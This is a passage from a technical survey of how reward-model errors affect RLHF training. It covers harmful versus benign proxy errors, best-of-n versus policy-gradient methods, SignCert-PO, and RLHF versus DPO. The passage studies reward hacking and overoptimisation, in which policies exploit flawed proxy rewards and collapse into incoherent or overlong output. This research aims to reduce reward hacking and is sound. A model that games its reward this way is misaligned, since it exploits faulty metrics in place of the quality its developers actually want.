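Suppose a policy writes an excellent response 1% of the time, a mediocre one 20% of the time, and each of 79 bad ones 1% of the time. Their gold scores are 1, 0.8 and −1 respectively, the values in one of the paper's simulations, so the average score is −0.62. A response's rate is its probability times the difference between its score and the average, which is 0.20 × 1.42 = 0.284 for the mediocre response and 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016 for the excellent one. The mediocre response gains so much faster that the excellent one at first becomes less probable, even though the reward is perfect.

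Now suppose a proxy wrongly gives the mediocre response −1. The average falls to −0.98, only the excellent response is above it, and training moves straight towards that response. The error has helped. Shang and colleagues sort errors by effects of this kind:

| Error in the proxy | Usual effect |
|---|---|
| A bad response scores above the best one | Harmful: the policy may learn to write it |
| A bad response gets a middling score and is more probable than the best one | Harmful: progress slows |
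| A wrong score is below the policy's starting average | Benign, unless the response is the best one |
| The starting policy rarely writes the response | Benign |
| A mediocre response gets a low score and is more probable than the best one | Beneficial: progress speeds up |

They prove that a mediocre response can delay training for any length of time if the best response is rare enough. Their bounds on the two training times guarantee a slowdown by a factor proportional to p^(−1/13), where p is the best response's starting probability. Making that response a million times rarer raises the guaranteed factor only about threefold, though the real delay could be longer.

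The delay may disappear if the mediocre and excellent responses have features in common, because raising the probability of one then also raises the probability of the other. Good and excellent answers to the same question often have much in common, so real language models may stall less than the example suggests.

The researchers did find stalling in a real model, Qwen3-1.7B, which they trained with GRPO on prompts with two added constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each constraint met, and the other gave a point only for meeting both. When the policy started out much better at one constraint, it could end up learning only that one with partial credit, whereas it learned both with the all-or-nothing reward. The researchers also found cases where partial credit worked better, so starting probabilities alone don't determine which reward is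 better.

Best-of-n doesn't train the policy, so it can't stall during training or benefit from reward-model errors that prevent stalling. It is also more vulnerable to errors on rare responses. As in the earlier example with 200 responses, best-of-n fails whenever the sample includes a bad response that the proxy ranks first, whereas a policy gradient initially weights that response's advantage by its small probability. The same proxy could therefore make best-of-n fail but barely harm a short PPO run.

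#### How close proxy training stays to gold training

Shang and colleagues also give a condition under which training on the proxy and training on gold produce nearly the same policy. Let P be the starting probability of all the responses on which the two rewards differ, and Δ the largest difference. If

P · Δ ≤ 2ε / exp(10·B²·T)

then the two policies stay within ε of each other up to training time T. Here ε limits the difference in the probability they give to any set of responses, and B is the length of the longest feature vector.

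For any fixed T, the policies therefore converge to each other as the proxy's errors shrink or become confined to rarer responses. But the guarantee weakens very quickly as T grows. With B = 1 and ε = 0.05, P·Δ must be below about 5 in a million at T = 1, and below about 2 in 10 billion at T = 2. One unit of time is also very little training. If responses share no features, no logit can rise by more than 0.5 in that time.

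The proof assumes a policy whose logits are linear in fixed features, exact gradients instead of estimates from samples, and a single prompt. A real language model learns its features and uses them across many prompts, so an error on one prompt can change its responses to others.

#### Harm-aware accuracy

Based on this classification, Shang and colleagues propose harm-aware accuracy as a better way to score reward models. It counts a misranked example as correct if every rejected response scores below the policy's average proxy score. For instance, if the preferred response scores 0.1, the rejected one 0.3 and the policy averages 0.5, the example counts as correct because neither response is likely to gain probability. A variant gives more weight to responses the policy is likely to write.

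They tested these measures by training four language models, each with 1 to 3 billion parameters, against each of 13 reward models and scoring the results with a separate gold reward model. They trained with RLOO, a policy-gradient method that compares each response's reward with the average for other responses to the same prompt. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in gold score better than ordinary accuracy, but its rank correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. With 13 reward models, a rank correlation has to be about 0.56 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

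Weighting by probability did not consistently make accuracy more predictive. This suggests that errors on rare responses are not the main reason ordinary accuracy predicts poorly, at least for these models and data. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 was much less predictive than accuracy on the prompts used for training.

### Errors among the best responses

*Chasing the Tail* (2025), by contrast, attributes nearly all the harm to errors at the top of the ranking. Zhang, Wang and colleagues assume that the starting policy's gold scores are uniform between 0 and 1, and that the proxy uses the same set of scores but assigns them to the wrong responses. They then calculate the gold score of the best policy under a KL penalty. This policy weights each response by exp(proxy score/β), so an error matters exponentially more at the top than at the bottom.

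The table applies their formula to proxies that reverse the order within one part of the ranking. Lower values of β let the policy diverge further.

| Proxy | Ranking agreement | Gold at β = 0.1 (1.3 nats) | Gold at β = 0.033 (2.4 nats) | Gold at β = 0.01 (3.6 nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 100% | 0.900 | 0.967 | 0.990 |
| Worst 10% reversed | 99% | 0.900 | 0.967 | 0.990 |
| Best 10% reversed | 99% | 0.890 | 0.925 | 0.910 |
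| Worst 90% reversed | 19% | 0.642 | 0.925 | 0.990 |

At 3.6 nats, the proxy with 19% agreement produces a nearly perfect policy, while one of the proxies with 99% agreement already causes overoptimisation. With less optimisation, that 99% proxy produces the better policy.

The researchers tested the idea with rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria that a language model checks one by one. GPT-4.1 refined each rubric by looking for differences between two responses. The researchers then used the rubrics as the reward to train an 8-billion-parameter policy with GRPO. Refining the rubric on one pair of responses from a stronger model, rather than a weaker one, raised the policy's win rate by 3.3 points on a set of general prompts, 0.3 on LMArena prompts, 4.1 on medical prompts and 3.1 on financial prompts. The gains are small, and GPT-4.1 was also the judge, but all four are in the predicted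 direction.

This need not conflict with the claim that errors on rare responses are benign, even though a policy's best responses are often rare, because the two analyses describe different stages of optimisation. Zhang and colleagues describe the endpoint under a KL penalty, where a high enough score outweighs a low starting probability. Shang and colleagues examine how the policy changes during training, when a rare response has little influence until it becomes more common. As training succeeds, top responses do become common, and errors among them start to matter. In both analyses, errors on low-scoring responses do little harm.

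Update rules should therefore differ most when the proxy inaccurately scores rare, high-scoring responses. Best-of-n with large n finds these responses immediately, while policy-gradient training may reach them late or never. Improving the proxy's accuracy on just those responses would make the methods' results more similar than raising its average accuracy would.

### Accurate rewards that train slowly

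*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* identifies another reason update rules may disagree, even when the proxy ranks every response correctly. If the proxy gives nearly the same score to everything the policy writes, the reward has low variance, the gradient is small, and the gold score rises slowly. Ranking accuracy doesn't measure this variance. The variance also depends on the policy. A reward model that clearly separates one policy's responses may give nearly equal scores to another's, so the best reward model can differ between policies.

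Two proxies can both rank four responses correctly but score them on different scales, such as 3, 2, 1 and 0 for the first and 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 and 0 for the second. Best-of-n returns the same response with both. A plain policy gradient with a fixed step size initially moves 100 times more slowly with the second. With a KL penalty of β = 1, the optimum also differs. If the four responses start out equally probable, the best becomes 20 times as probable as the worst under the first proxy but only 3% more probable under the second. GRPO without a KL penalty treats the two proxies identically because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards.

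Gao and colleagues point out that the Adam optimiser, which they used for PPO, also cancels an overall change in the scale of the loss. However, rescaling can't fix low variance when the true differences between a policy's responses are small compared with the proxy's random errors, because dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the errors as well.

### Updates in the wrong direction

Ono and colleagues start from the assumption that reward hacking often happens because the proxy gets an advantage's sign wrong. To a first approximation, and ignoring the effects of other responses, a training step changes the log-probability of a response by

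step size × advantage × (length of the response's gradient)²

The step size and the squared length can't be negative, so only the advantage's sign determines the direction of the change. If a response scores below the group's average under gold but above it under the proxy, the update reinforces the response when it should suppress it.

A developer without gold scores can't see these errors, but can estimate which signs are fragile. The last layer of a scalar reward model multiplies a vector of features h by a vector of weights. The smallest change to those weights that flips the sign of a response's advantage has length

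Δ = |advantage| / |h − average h of the group|

Their method, SignCert-PO, multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ. With ε = 0.1, a response with an advantage of 0.5 and features at a distance of 2 from the average has Δ = 0.5/2 = 0.25 and a weight of 0.6. If the distance is 10, Δ = 0.5/10 = 0.05 and the weight is −1, so the update pushes the response's probability down instead of up. The researchers choose ε for each batch so that a set fraction of responses gets a negative weight.

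The experiment compared SignCert-PO with Dr.GRPO, a variant of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation. Under Dr.GRPO, the share of wrong signs grew during training, and on-policy agreement fell towards 50% as the policy moved away from its starting point. SignCert-PO kept agreement around 60%. The table gives final win rates against reference responses, judged by the gold evaluator.

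| Task | Policy and proxy | Dr.GRPO | SignCert-PO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Pythia 1B | 21.0% | 60.0% | 39.0 |
| Summaries | Pythia 2.8B | 63.6% | 72.0% | 8.4 |
| Summaries | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66.9% | 66.0% | −0.9 |
| Summaries | Qwen2.5 3B | 89.9% | 91.2% | 1.3 |
| Instructions | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 26.9% | 48.6% | 21.7 |
| Instructions | Qwen2.5 3B | 42.3% | 50.8% | 8.5 |

Most of the 39-point difference in the first row comes from Dr.GRPO's decline late in training. At their best checkpoints, the two methods reached 55.8% and 62.1%, a difference of 6.3 points.

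#### Whether the difference shrinks with a better proxy

The difference between the rules is smaller for the larger models in two of the three comparisons. Ono and colleagues suggest that small proxies become inaccurate sooner and so benefit more from the correction. But the policy and the gold evaluator changed along with the proxy, and another of their results suggests that proxy size isn't the whole explanation. When they trained a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia policy against a 1-billion-parameter proxy, Dr.GRPO reached 87.3% and SignCert-PO 89.0%, a difference of only 1.7 points, even though the proxy was as small as in the first row.

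In two other tests, the researchers kept the policy and the proxy at 1 billion parameters and improved the proxy without enlarging it. In the first, they increased the preference data from 116,000 pairs, and the difference between the update rules narrowed, though above a million pairs the proxy overfitted and both rules did worse. In the second, they retrained the proxy during policy training so that it stayed accurate on the policy's current responses. Dr.GRPO then reached 57.6% and SignCert-PO 62.3%, so the difference fell from 39 points to 4.7. These runs used a single seed, but the change is large.

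This is the best available evidence that update rules give more similar results as the reward model improves. But it covers only two closely related rules on one task, and the reward model's improvement came from data rather than size.

Advantage signs are still an incomplete measure of harm. The researchers acknowledge that a large error on one response can shift the group's average and flip the advantage signs of other responses. The low score for the mediocre response in the earlier example would also count as an error under this measure, although that score speeds up training.

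### Predictions from the next step

If the direction of each update matters so much, checking whether the next step will raise the gold score might help predict overoptimisation. Ye and Benton (2026) tried this in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* while training Qwen3-8B to write short stories, using Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert whose judgment the proxy had to match.

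For a small step, the change in the expert's average score is roughly proportional to the average of

expert score × proxy advantage

over the policy's current responses. They also made a more exact estimate by comparing the actual change in the policy's weights with the direction that would raise the expert score fastest. Both are first-order estimates, which treat the effect of a step as a straight line.

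Summed over a run, the estimates overwhelmingly predicted a rising expert score, even while the real score was falling. The gradient-based estimate did predict a fall around step 560, but a much smaller one than occurred. Ye and Benton suggest that failures such as incoherence, hallucination and excessive length make the score collapse much more suddenly than it rises.

Sampling could add to the problem. Each training step used 64 responses, so a failure that affects 0.5% of responses would be missing from about 73% of steps. A developer might see good agreement on the current responses shortly before a collapse.

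Other local measures, including advantage signs, have the same weakness. They can show that the proxy is currently steering the policy well, but predicting the result of hundreds of steps also requires knowing how the proxy will score responses the policy doesn't yet write.

### RLHF and DPO under misspecification

RLHF with a separate reward model and offline DPO can reach the same optimum if the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the data are plentiful and cover the possible responses, and both the reward model and the policy are flexible enough. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) proves that the two methods behave differently under different kinds of misspecification. It also attributes part of the performance gap between them to how efficiently each learns from limited data. Its experiments used only small models.

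RLHF and DPO can give different results even with a perfect reward model. Suppose responses A, B and C have gold scores of 2, 1 and 0, the starting policy writes each a third of the time, and β = 1. Suppose also that the policy always gives B and C equal probability. RLHF with the gold scores then trains the policy to write A 69% of the time. DPO trains it to write A 58% of the time if every pair in its data compares A with B, and 79% if every pair compares A with C. The results differ because DPO fits the labelled comparisons, whereas RLHF maximises the average reward over the policy's own responses.

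Now suppose the policy can tell B from C but the reward model can't. With enough comparisons of all three pairs, DPO learns to prefer B to C, while RLHF never does. A larger reward model could fix this second problem, but not the first. Better reward models should therefore make the two methods' results converge only when the policy can represent the target.

Ono and colleagues compared DPO and Dr.GRPO on summaries with Pythia 1B, and which method looked better depended on when training stopped. DPO had the higher win rate at the end of training (49.2% against 21.0%), but Dr.GRPO was slightly ahead at the best checkpoints (55.8% against 52.3%).

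### Experiments that vary both size and update rule

Gao and colleagues varied the size of the proxy reward model under both best-of-n and PPO, and larger proxies helped with both. They don't say whether the difference between the methods shrank as the proxies grew. Ma and colleagues also used reward models of several sizes with both methods, but their PPO runs were too unstable to show a trend.

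Best-of-n doesn't train the policy, so neither experiment compares two training rules. Shang and colleagues got similar results when they replaced RLOO with GRPO, but these rules are closely related, and their 13 reward models did not vary in size in a controlled way. None of these studies tests a range of reward-model sizes with clearly different training rules, such as PPO, GRPO and online DPO.

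An experiment to test this could use proxies of four sizes from one model family, trained on the same gold-labelled comparisons. The researchers would train the same starting policy against each proxy with PPO, GRPO and online DPO, choosing the settings for each rule without looking at gold scores. They would also train it against the gold evaluator with all three rules, to measure how much the rules differ when the reward is perfect. With three seeds for each combination, this would take 45 runs.

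The researchers would compare the policies at equal proxy scores as well as at the end of training, because the same KL divergence means different things for different rules. If the gold scores under the three rules converged as the proxy grew, until they differed no more than in the runs trained on gold, the remaining differences would come from the rules themselves. If the gold scores stayed further apart than that even with the largest proxy, size alone would not make the choice of rule unimportant. Repeating the runs with proxies of one size, trained on increasing amounts of data, would show whether any convergence depends on the proxy's size or its accuracy.
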